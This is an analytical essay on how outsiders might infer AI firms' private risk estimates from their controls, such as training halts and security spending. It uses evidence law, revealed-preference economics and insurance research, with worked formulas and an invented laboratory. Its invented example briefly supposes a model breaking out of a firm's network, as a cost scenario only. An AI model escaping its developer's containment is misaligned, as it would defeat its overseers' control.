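# Reading AI firms' internal controls as evidence of their private risk estimates

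## Why outsiders read a firm's controls for what it believes

AI developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. They see the test results, the security incidents and the half-trained models, and they decide which of these to publish. An outsider who wants to know how dangerous they think their work is can read what they write about it, or can look at the precautions they take and work back to the danger their leaders had in mind. The second route treats conduct as evidence of belief, much as a neighbour's new burglar alarm suggests that the neighbour fears burglars. (Or that an insurer insisted on the alarm, which is the sort of complication that makes the method hard.)

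An internal control, or control, is a rule, check, budget, staff position or contract term that a firm uses to limit what can go wrong in its own work. Locked server rooms and insurance policies are both controls. A firm's private risk estimate is what its decision-makers believe about the probability and size of harm, whether or not they have written it down or published it. Outsiders use the firm's controls to infer that estimate.

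In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons, including a need for tighter security and wider monitoring, and mentions "great cost and delays" to research. It gives no probability of an accident. How likely did the people who ordered the halt think an accident was, and how bad did they expect it to be?

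A halt like this is an example of a review gate, a point at which training, internal use or release must stop until the work passes a stated check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the large run went ahead on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Many gates belong to a safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

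### What public statements leave open

Developers talk about risk constantly, but a warning or a reassurance is easy to issue, and the same words reach investors, regulators, customers, recruits and rivals. Outsiders therefore look for evidence of what developers believe in their training schedules and insurance policies.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI did so on 8 June. Both companies were also warning the public about AI at the time. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring on regulation that would sideline its competitors. It also reported that Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the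 industry, thought the two companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a public backlash before they sold shares.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, takes the opposite view. It cites private conversations and early statements as signs that the founders of AI companies are sincerely afraid. It also argues that some of them have begun to play down the danger as pressure from investors and regulators grows, and gives OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as its example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) also records that Altman's message has changed since 2015, when he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

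If Sacks and Marcus are right, the leaders think the risk is lower than they say publicly, and if the essay is right, they think it is higher. Outsiders can't correct for this bias because they don't know whether the statements consistently overstate or understate the risk. Altman's change of tone could equally be a change of mind.

A firm can revise its promises about future conduct. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company rolled this back in February 2026. Careful wording can also make a firm's beliefs hard to infer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in its Astra model, which it could say whether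 it thought the chance was 2% or 60%.

Candour does not solve the problem either, because listeners discount it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the public's dislike of AI to a "crisis of trust" in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said people suspect that companies are always devising new ways to take advantage of them.

### The captain and his ship

Lawyers faced this problem in *Wright v. Doe d. Tatham*, an English case of the 1830s about the will of a man named Marsden, who had left part of his property to Wright, a former servant. Tatham, the heir, argued that Marsden had not been mentally fit to make a will. Wright produced three letters that acquaintances had sent to Marsden on business and social matters. None of the writers described Marsden as sane, but their letters suggested that they thought him competent, because people do not write to a man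 about settling a dispute if they think he cannot follow it.

The courts refused to admit the letters. One of the judges, Baron Parke, reasoned that they amounted to the writers' opinions, given without an oath or cross-examination, and that conduct could not be admitted as evidence where the bare opinion would be excluded. He gave the example of a deceased sea captain who, "after examining every part of the vessel, embarked in it with his family". Parke thought a court could not take the voyage as proof that the ship was seaworthy, but the example has since become the standard illustration of actions that are worth more than words.

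American law later went the other way. In *United States v. Zenni*, government agents searching the premises of a suspected bookmaker answered the phone several times, and the callers tried to place bets. The federal judge, Bertelsman (1980), admitted the calls as evidence that the premises were used for taking bets. He quoted with approval a scholar's argument that conduct is free of at least one danger, lying, since "a man does not lie to himself". People put up umbrellas to keep dry, not to tell anyone that it is raining, so an observer can infer rain from the umbrellas without relying on anyone's honesty.

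The argument depends on the firm not acting for an audience. If a firm restricts its own network and tells nobody, the restriction is evidence of what it believes about the risk. Halting a training run is weaker evidence when the firm publishes a post about it, because the halt may be partly meant to influence readers.

*Implied Assertions and Federal Rule of Evidence 801* (Seidelson, 1986) gives three reasons the captain's voyage might not show that his ship was seaworthy. He may have sailed to reassure passengers and cargo shippers. He may have seriously doubted the ship but feared losing a commission he badly needed. Or he may have sincerely trusted the ship after inspecting it badly. Seidelson would still admit the evidence, because the captain bet his own life and his family's on the ship, but only after the side relying on the voyage had given reason to think the other motives unlikely.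 It seems right that anyone who infers an AI firm's belief from a control should likewise have to address the rival explanations first.

One of Seidelson's complaints matters less here than it did in court. The official committee note to the American rules, reprinted in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), separates the inference from conduct to belief from the inference from belief to the fact believed. A court wants to know whether the ship was sound, so a careless inspection ruins the evidence. Someone studying an AI firm's private risk estimate first needs to know only what its leaders believe, and even a captain who overlooked the rot believed the hull was sound. A control may therefore be good evidence of what the leaders fear, even if it does little to prove that their models are dangerous.

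The captain showed confidence by sailing, whereas a firm that halts a run is like a captain who stays in port. A firm that goes ahead without a precaution is more like the captain who sails, except that most of the people it puts at risk are strangers.

### From tastes to beliefs

Economists developed a similar idea. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the American economist Paul Samuelson set out in a 1938 paper to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". Nobody could measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a good, so Samuelson proposed to work from purchases alone. His method became known as revealed preference, which means inferring what someone values or believes from the choices they make. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to use a consumer's choices to tell whether a price change had left them better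 or worse off.

If a shopper buys bundle *a* at prices *p* when another bundle *b* would have cost no more (*p·b* ≤ *p·a*), the shopper has revealed a preference for *a* over *b*. For example, suppose someone with $10 buys four coffees for $10 when four teas would have cost $8. If they are consistent, they will choose the four teas only when they can't afford the four coffees. With enough purchases at different prices and incomes, an economist can narrow down what the same person would buy at new prices.

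All this assumes that the shopper knows what is in the cup. As Beck points out, models of consumer choice usually assume that people's beliefs about their options are correct, and the models fail when those beliefs are wrong. In an example Beck borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what Sam will eat next.

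An economist studying shopping assumes what shoppers believe and infers what they prefer from what they buy. Someone reading a firm's controls has to do the reverse, and must know or assume how much the firm's leaders would mind a given harm before inferring how likely they think it is. The stricter philosophical version of Samuelson's idea, on which a preference is only a pattern in choices, doesn't help here, because the estimate is interesting as something that existed before the control and caused it.

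*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows how hard it can be to tell people's tastes from their beliefs by looking at their choices. In the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $100, and if the other player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, combining two tastes (caring only about one's own payoff, or equally about both players') with three sets of beliefs about what the other player will accept.

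A selfish proposer splitting $100 does best by offering $25 if he thinks that an offer of nothing has an even chance of acceptance and that the chance climbs steadily to certainty at $50. Suppose the same proposer instead thinks the chance starts at zero, rises to two in three at $40, and reaches certainty at $50. Offering $40 then earns him $40 on average, while offering $50 earns him a sure $50, so he offers half. Four of Manski's six types offer half, including selfish and fair-minded ones.

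The identification problem is that one choice fits many combinations of beliefs, values and constraints. For example, leaders who think an accident is unlikely but dread it may pause a training run for two weeks, and so may leaders who think an accident is likely but expect to cope with it.

Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities instead of relying on their choices alone. That works fairly well in surveys, where respondents usually have little to gain by distorting their answers. Asking an AI firm produces more public statements, with all the problems those have. Still, his remedy is a reason to consider a firm's statements alongside its controls and note where the two disagree.

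### Whose belief, which harm, what period

Before any inference can start, the outsider has to settle what the estimate is an estimate of.

Board members, the chief executive, safety staff and lawyers at the same company can all hold different estimates of risk, and a control is evidence about the people with the power to adopt it. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) set these remarks beside the work of the lawyers preparing the company's prospectus, who have their own reasons for describing risk in a particular way. A control can also be a compromise that matches nobody's view, as when the safety staff ask for three months and the chief executive grants two weeks.

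An estimate of what a firm believes about risk also has to specify the harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he worries about an untrustworthy actor getting hold of very strong AI and finds the focus on bioweapons sensible, but he has called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". A single figure for his view of "AI risk" would hide this difference. His remarks, which the Future of Life Institute collected, come from one interview.

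The most important distinction is between a loss to the firm and harm to the public. An accident that hurts outsiders can also hurt the firm through lawsuits and lost customers, but limited liability means that the firm's owners can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm. OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at a reported $852 billion, so a $2 trillion disaster and a $20 trillion one would be much the same financially for its owners. A precaution that makes sense purely as protection for the firm may therefore reveal very little about what its leaders expect to happen to everyone else.

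Different controls can also reflect concerns about different periods. A firm may restrict network access because it is worried about next week, and may fund a large safety research budget because it is worried about the next decade. The risk estimate behind a temporary halt covers the time before better safeguards are ready. That estimate can fall sharply as soon as the safeguards start working, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI in general.

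Suppose an outsider studies a laboratory's two-week halt to find out how dangerous the laboratory thinks its new model is, and arrives at 5%. That might mean the head of security saw a 5% chance of a break-out during those two weeks that would cost $200 million to clean up, an expected loss of $10 million. Or it might mean the chief executive sees a 5% chance of a $1 trillion public disaster within ten years, an expected loss of $50 billion, which is 5,000 times as much. The difference in period matters even on its own, because a 5% risk that recurred independently every fortnight would add up to about 74% over a year, while 5% spread evenly over ten years is about 0.02% a fortnight. A regulator told only "5%" would not know whether to ask for better security or a halt to the whole programme.

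A fully specified question might be, "On the day of the halt, what probability did the executives who ordered it assign to this run causing at least $1 billion of damage outside the company before the new monitoring was working?" A leaked memo or sworn testimony could show that an answer to this question was wrong.

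## Calculating what a control implies about perceived risk

Leaders who adopt a costly control presumably think it is worth the money, so an outsider can use its cost to estimate roughly how much risk they perceive. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected harm of $100.

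Let *p* be the probability that a firm's leaders put on a loss over some period, *L* the cost of that loss to the firm, and *e* the share of the expected loss that they think a control would remove. Their expected loss is *p·L* without the control and *p*·(1 − *e*)·*L* with it, so the control saves them *p·e·L*. It may also please customers, satisfy a regulator or protect against some other accident, and *B* is the value of all these other benefits. If the control costs *C*, it is worth adopting when

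*C* ≤ *p·e·L* + *B*

and rearranging this gives the lowest probability that would justify it:

*p* ≥ (*C* − *B*) / (*e·L*)

All of these quantities are the leaders' own estimates on the day they decided. If they expected a halt to cost $50 million and it actually cost $200 million, the calculation uses $50 million. The result is only a lower limit, since someone who pays $20 for a smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $500.

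A refused control gives an upper limit instead. Leaders who considered a control and rejected it presumably thought *p* was below (*C* − *B*) / (*e·L*). This limit is weak if they doubted the control would work, because a small *e* makes the fraction large. If a safety measure costs $200 million and would remove only 1% of a $20 billion loss, refusing it makes financial sense at any probability below 100%. Leaders may also refuse a measure because they expect a rival to cause the same disaster anyway, which makes *e* small however good the measure is.

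### An invented example

Suppose an AI firm delays a training run to improve its security, at a cost of $200 million. Its leaders fear that the model could break out of the firm's network and cost the firm $20 billion, and they think the new security would remove 25% of that risk. Let *p* be the probability they assign to a breakout without the new security. If they expect no other benefits, the delay's expected saving is 25% of $20 billion times *p*, or $5 billion × *p*. They accepted a cost of $200 million, which implies that they put *p* at 4% or more.

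If the delay also helps the laboratory win a government contract worth $150 million in profit, the fear of a break-out has to account for only the remaining $50 million, and the minimum falls to 1%. If the contract is worth $200 million, the minimum is zero.

The table shows how the answer moves when one figure changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the invented example | Lowest *p* that justifies the delay |
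|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Other benefits are worth $150 million | 1% |
| The new security removes only 5% of the risk | 20% |
| The loss to the firm is $5 billion | 16% |
| The loss to the firm is $100 billion | 0.8% |

Knowing that a firm rejected a control can narrow the range. Suppose the laboratory's security team also asked for a second measure, which would have cost $300 million and removed a further 25% of the original risk, and the leaders refused. Their refusal implies that *p* is below 6%, so the two decisions together place it between 4% and 6%. Outsiders can rarely estimate *p* this narrowly, partly because they seldom hear about the controls a firm turned down.

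*B* is hard to estimate because firms have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier has no legal liability for the chatbot's mistakes and suffers no harm to its reputation. It still invests in safety because a safer model saves its customers money, so they will pay more for access. Tsoy models only small errors, such as unqualified advice, and not catastrophes. A real supplier could therefore spend heavily on safety even if its leaders weren't worried about a catastrophe.

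When an outsider does not know *e*, it is safest to set it at 100%, which lowers the invented laboratory's minimum to 1%. Research on computer security offers a tighter limit. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm keeps adding security until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of function linking spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends this figure to executives as a benchmark.

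The rule implies that a firm that sensibly spends $200 million on security expects to lose at least $540 million without it, which is 2.7% of $20 billion. But the 37% limit depends on the function. Under looser conditions, the best amount to spend can approach 100% of the expected loss, which lowers the minimum back to 1%. The model also suits things a firm can buy a little at a time, like staff hours, better than a decision to stop a training run.

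### When leaders dread the loss

The calculation so far assumes that the leaders are risk-neutral, so they treat a 4% chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $800 million. Risk-averse leaders would pay more than $800 million to remove that risk, so they would buy a control at a lower probability of loss than risk-neutral leaders would. Ignoring risk aversion therefore leads to overestimating how likely the leaders think the loss is.

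Suppose the laboratory is worth $25 billion and its leaders mind every halving of that value equally, so that falling from $25 billion to $12.5 billion is as bad as falling from there to $6.25 billion. Economists represent this attitude with a logarithm. Without the delay, the leaders' average satisfaction is

(1 − *p*)·ln 25 + *p*·ln 5

because an accident would leave the firm with $5 billion. With the delay, the firm is $200 million poorer either way but three-quarters as likely to have the accident:

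(1 − 0.75*p*)·ln 24.8 + 0.75*p*·ln 4.8

The two are equal when *p* is about 2.1%. Dread has roughly halved the minimum, even though nothing about the control or the accident has changed. (The deductible a household chooses on its insurance raises the same puzzle about dread and belief.)

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk-neutral. That seems reasonable for a large company whose shareholders own many other stocks, but less so for a start-up whose founder has a whole fortune invested in it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also expects founders in a young industry to be overconfident. Unlike risk aversion, overconfidence doesn't distort the calculation, because an overconfident founder really believes *p* is low.

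### One control, many beliefs

The identification problem arises because the inequality constrains only the product of *p*, *e* and *L*. The hypothetical laboratory's delay shows that *p·e·L* was at least $200 million, but an outsider needs estimates of *e* and *L* from other sources to calculate the minimum *p*.

Economists usually fill such gaps with assumptions, and Manski gives an example of how badly that can go. Researchers who studied why young people go to college made assumptions about how students predict their future earnings, for instance that they take their own ability into account. If students ignore their ability, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, an outsider who assumes that a firm's leaders trust a safety measure may wrongly conclude from their refusal to use it that they don't fear the accident.

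Manski also doubts that everyone has a single probability in mind, and suggests letting people answer with a range. A board might think the chance of a break-out is between 1% and 10%, and approve a control because it wants to be safe even if the chance is 10%. The calculation would then reflect the top of the board's range, which could be well above its best guess.

Developers can disagree about how hard safety is to achieve as well as about how bad an accident would be. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer divides its computing power between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A parameter called *A* measures how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, and developers can hold different beliefs about its value.

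In a simple version of the model, safety grows with the square root of the computing used for it and does not depend on performance. A developer who thinks *A* is 20 then expects to need only a quarter of the computing that a developer who thinks it is 10 would need for the same odds. Both believe that a system with no safety work would certainly end in disaster. The first developer uses less computing because it expects safety work to be more effective, so an outsider would be wrong to infer that it thinks AI is harmless.

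The difference matters to a government that wants to support the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues found that if one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, then subsidising the worried developer's computing is better for safety than subsidising the rival's. If the developers instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the *less* worried one. That developer gives up more safety than its rival when it falls behind, and a lead relieves the pressure to do so. A large safety budget alone doesn't show which kind of worry is behind it. These findings come from solving the model by computer for many chosen values, so there may be exceptions.

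#### Money that is worth less after a disaster

Money may also be worth more in some futures than in others, which economists call state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, the same indifference means she puts the chance at 18%.

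The example is adapted from one in letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the method of inferring beliefs from bets. Savage conceded that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a political expert expects a certain candidate to win an election and thinks the victory would be such a disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she won by predicting it. Her bets will mislead anyone who tries to infer her forecast from them. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect, so even an executive who thinks it quite likely has no financial reason to insure against it or bet on it. The absence of such insurance or bets is therefore not evidence that the executive thinks extinction unlikely.

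Unlike insurance, a precaution makes the disaster less likely instead of paying out afterwards. Someone with no use for money after a catastrophe may still spend a great deal now to prevent one. So for the worst risks, a halted training run could be much better evidence of perceived risk than an insurance policy.

Tsakas proposes a way around the problem with bets. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting a promising drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, reveal what she really thinks. If she thinks the chance that he had the drug is 60% if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't, she must think he has a two-in-three chance of recovering, because only that figure makes the 60% and 30% average out to 50%. The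 method is ingenious, but using it on an AI firm would require persuading its leaders to take a carefully designed series of bets.

#### Leaders who may not be rational

All of this assumes that people act sensibly on what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what follows without that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs. It then proves that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of what the agent wants.

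A laboratory that delays its training run may fear an accident and act on that fear. It may also want an accident but always choose the actions least likely to cause one, or it may want nothing and delay out of habit. Watching it for longer would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is probably simpler than both.

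People reject the perverse laboratory because of what they already assume about human beings, not because of the laboratory's record. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they see "no reason for despair", since a few of them might be enough to infer the rest from data. Two would help a great deal with an AI firm: that its leaders would rather avoid the accident, and that they do not knowingly give up more for a control than it is worth to them. Both seem reasonable, although the second might not hold for a frightened board.

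Comparisons over time need fewer outside figures. Suppose the same leaders pay $200 million for a control one year and $600 million for an almost identical one the next. If *B* is zero in both years and *e* and *L* have not changed, the minimum *p* has tripled, whatever the values of *e* and *L*. Even when the calculation gives no usable probability, a worried firm may still be more likely than an unworried one to adopt the control, and a likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely.

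### Losses beyond bankruptcy

*L* is the loss to the firm, which can't exceed the firm's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects people who might harm others. Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof when they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 who faces a legal bill of $100,000 will treat it as a bill for $30,000, because the victims can't collect the rest. In another, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

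In Shavell's model, the care people take depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause, they take less care the poorer they are, and below a certain level of assets they take none. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care pay nothing even if an accident happens. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful, and some will take proper care even though they could not pay for all the harm.

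Under a negligence rule, a control that meets the legal standard removes all of the firm's liability, so *e* can be close to 100% for the firm even if the accident remains almost as likely as before. An outsider who calculated *e* from the smaller reduction in danger to the public would get a *p* that was much too high.

Limited liability caps *L* at the value of the firm. Consider two laboratories, each worth $20 billion, whose leaders care only about money. The first laboratory's leaders see a 4% chance of a lawsuit that would bankrupt it and no chance of anything worse. The second's see a 1% chance of such a lawsuit and a 3% chance of human extinction. Both groups see a 4% chance of losing everything the firm has, so both will pay up to $200 million for a control that removes a quarter of that risk. An observer therefore can't tell from the purchase which group thinks its work has a 3%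 chance of killing everyone.

The ceiling on the owners' losses also makes it easy to use the wrong loss in the calculation. If an outsider enters $2 trillion of damage to the public when the owners can lose only $20 billion, the implied minimum probability is 0.04% instead of 4%.

How much an AI developer can lose varies widely. Trout asked which developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it without much trouble, while many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI's ability to pay was unclear because it was valued at $300 billion but had heavy losses and few assets it could easily sell. Its valuation has since almost tripled, so its controls are now better evidence of how likely its leaders think a $20 billion accident is. Trout concluded, with some surprise,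 that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main distortion.

Having little to lose can make a firm more careful. Trout reports an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that a firm facing ruin gets safety at a discount, because the money it spends on safety might otherwise go to its victims. The discount roughly equals the chance of ruin that remains once the precaution is in place, so it hardly matters when that chance is 3% but halves the price of safety when it is 50%. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that when people are risk-averse, some who could not pay for the harm they might cause will spend more on care than some who could. A poorer firm with stricter controls than a richer one is therefore not necessarily more worried.

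Real leaders also care about things that don't appear on a balance sheet, including their own lives and their children's. These concerns raise the upper limit on *L*, but an outsider can't tell by how much. A chief executive who would give almost anything to prevent extinction might stop a training run over a one-in-a-million risk.

### From society's spending to a firm's

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated the monetary value of reducing extinction risk for society as a whole. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

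In Jones's model, one imaginary person stands for everybody. This person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk δ(*x*) that everyone dies at the end of a period of about ten years. The aim is to choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))·β·*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings now, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β is a discount for having to wait. At the best level of spending, one more dollar on safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, this works out as

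*s* / (1 − *s*) = η·δ·*v*

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones illustrates the formula with an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

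Jones then solved a fuller version in which half of the risk remains however much is spent, and spending a year's GDP would halve the rest. The best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, without counting any benefit to future generations. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers this to 8.3%. Jones also tried 10 million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the cases it was best to spend nothing.

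To run the model backwards, solve for the risk:

δ = *s* / [(1 − *s*)·η·*v*]

If η were 0.01, a society that carefully chose to spend 0.1% of GDP would believe the extinction risk was about 0.06%. But Jones picked 0.01 as a low figure, and η is usually nearer 0.2 in the fuller model, which would lower the implied risk to about 0.003%. The implied risk also depends on the value placed on a life. In Jones's results, spending 8.3% of GDP is best both for a society that sees a 0.5% risk and values a life at $10 million and for one that sees a 1% risk and values a life at $5 million.

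Spending nothing is hard to interpret too. Jones's approximation implies that zero is the right amount if the risk is below about a third of 1%, or below about 1.7% if safety spending is five times less effective. As with a refused control, a firm that doubts the money would help can look like one that is confident there is no danger.

The backward calculation makes sense for a whole society, because Jones's imaginary person pays the full cost of safety and would suffer the full loss. A firm pays for its controls but would bear only a small part of the harm. Jones notes that AI laboratories' decisions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people outside the firm. Suppose the invented laboratory's $200 million delay cut the risk of human extinction by a quarter. At $10 million each, the lives of roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the delay would be worth its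 cost to the United States even if the risk were only one in four million. Treating the laboratory as a miniature society would therefore suggest that its leaders might see a risk as low as that. If they had only the firm's $20 billion at stake, they would need to see a risk of at least 4% to justify the delay.

A firm also has no equivalent of GDP to divide its spending by. Revenue does not serve this purpose, because a start-up can spend more than its entire revenue on safety, or on anything else, as long as investors cover its losses.

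Adding the value of the leaders' own lives to the firm's loss barely changes the total. Ten executives at $10 million each add $100 million, which is 0.5% of a $20 billion loss. But executives pay for controls mostly with other people's money, and each may be willing to spend far more than $10 million of it to stay alive.

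## What economists have learned from the choices of insurance buyers and regulators

The invented laboratory made a single decision, and nobody could look up how often such laboratories have accidents. Economists have had much better data on drivers, homeowners and government officials, who made hundreds or thousands of similar decisions while someone recorded the prices and losses. Most of these researchers were measuring values rather than beliefs, so their results help someone reading an AI firm's controls mainly by showing what the method needs and how far wrong it can go.

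### Paying $100 for $25 of cover

A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the customer has to pay. Customers who want a smaller deductible pay a higher premium, so their choice shows how much they will pay to avoid a loss of known size. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) examined the choices of 50,000 customers of a large home insurer, who could pick a deductible of $100, $250, $500 or $1,000. Those who picked $500 paid an average premium of $715 a year, when they could have paid $615 with a $1,000 deductible. They paid the extra $100 a year to save $500 if they made a claim.

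Paying $100 for $500 of extra cover makes sense for a risk-neutral customer only if the chance of a claim is at least $100/$500, or 20%. About 5% of households claimed in a year, so the extra cover was worth around $25. Applying the last section's inequality to these homeowners would imply that they expected a claim every five years, though they made one about every twenty.

The homeowners may have expected that, and they may also have dreaded the loss. But when Sydnor fitted a standard model of risk aversion to their choices, it could explain them only if the homeowners were implausibly averse to risk. Losing $500 is unpleasant but not ruinous for most homeowners, and people that averse to losing it would also turn down small gambles that were heavily in their favour. Sydnor preferred the explanation that people give an unlikely loss more weight than its probability warrants.

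### Drivers who know their own odds

*Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) uses the records of all 105,800 drivers who took out a first policy with one Israeli car insurer over five years in the 1990s. On average, the company offered to lower the deductible by $182 for an extra $55 in premium. A risk-neutral driver should accept if they expect to make at least 0.30 claims a year. The average driver made 0.245 claims a year, so the extra cover returned about $45 for every $55 spent. Eighteen percent of drivers bought it.

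Those drivers might have been more accident-prone than the rest, or more cautious. To find out, Cohen and Einav used drivers' later claims to estimate how claim rates varied, and assumed that all the drivers knew their own rates. Taking the low deductible then put a lower limit on a driver's risk aversion and refusing it put an upper limit, just as adopting or refusing a control limits *p*. Because the insurer quoted different prices to different drivers, these limits fell in different places, and together they showed how risk aversion was distributed among the drivers.

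Most drivers were close to risk-neutral about sums of around $100, but a sizeable minority were not. Someone with the average level of risk aversion would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that won $100 or lost $56, but most drivers were closer to risk-neutral than that. If drivers choosing between the same few deductibles vary that much, the founders of AI companies may vary at least as much. It may therefore be unreliable to fill a gap in the calculation by assuming that a firm's leaders feel about risk as other executives do.

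Cohen and Einav found that riskier drivers also tended to be more risk-averse, but they warn against applying the pattern to other settings. Researchers have found the opposite in long-term care insurance and in car insurance in Illinois. So there is no general rule for guessing whether the AI firm facing the most risk will also be the most risk-averse.

Economists have studied the choice of deductible because the options on the menu differ only in money. The decision to buy insurance at all is harder to interpret. One customer, for example, insured the telephone wiring at home to get better service when it failed. An observer who ignored the better service would have concluded that this customer was very worried about the wiring. Most of an AI firm's controls are more like the telephone insurance than a deductible, because they bring benefits besides reducing risk.

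### When 2% looks like 8%

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues tried to separate dread from distorted probabilities in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013). They studied 4,170 American households that had each chosen separate deductibles for car collisions, other damage to the car, and the home. They used the insurer's records, which covered more than a million household-years for cars and about as many for homes, to estimate each household's chance of making a claim.

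In one of their examples, a household has a 5% chance of a claim and will pay at most $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be risk-neutral and act as though the chance were 10%, since 10% of $500 is $50. Or it may use the correct 5% and be fairly risk-averse. Both explanations fit this choice perfectly, but they imply different limits on what the household would pay to cut the deductible again, from $500 to $250. The risk-neutral household would pay $25, half as much for half the cover. The risk-averse one would pay only $18.61, because its aversion to a loss grows faster than the size of the loss, and it has already insured the worst part. An observer therefore needs a menu with at least three options to tell the two explanations apart.

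From these choices, the researchers estimated that households treated a 2% chance of a claim as if it were about 8%, a 5% chance as 11% and a 10% chance as 16%. When they accounted for this, their estimate of ordinary risk aversion fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. They also had to include a lot of random error in the model to fit the data. In simulations, the error changed about half of the households' choices, though usually by only one step on the menu. A single household's choice is therefore weak evidence of anything, and the same could easily be true of a single training halt.

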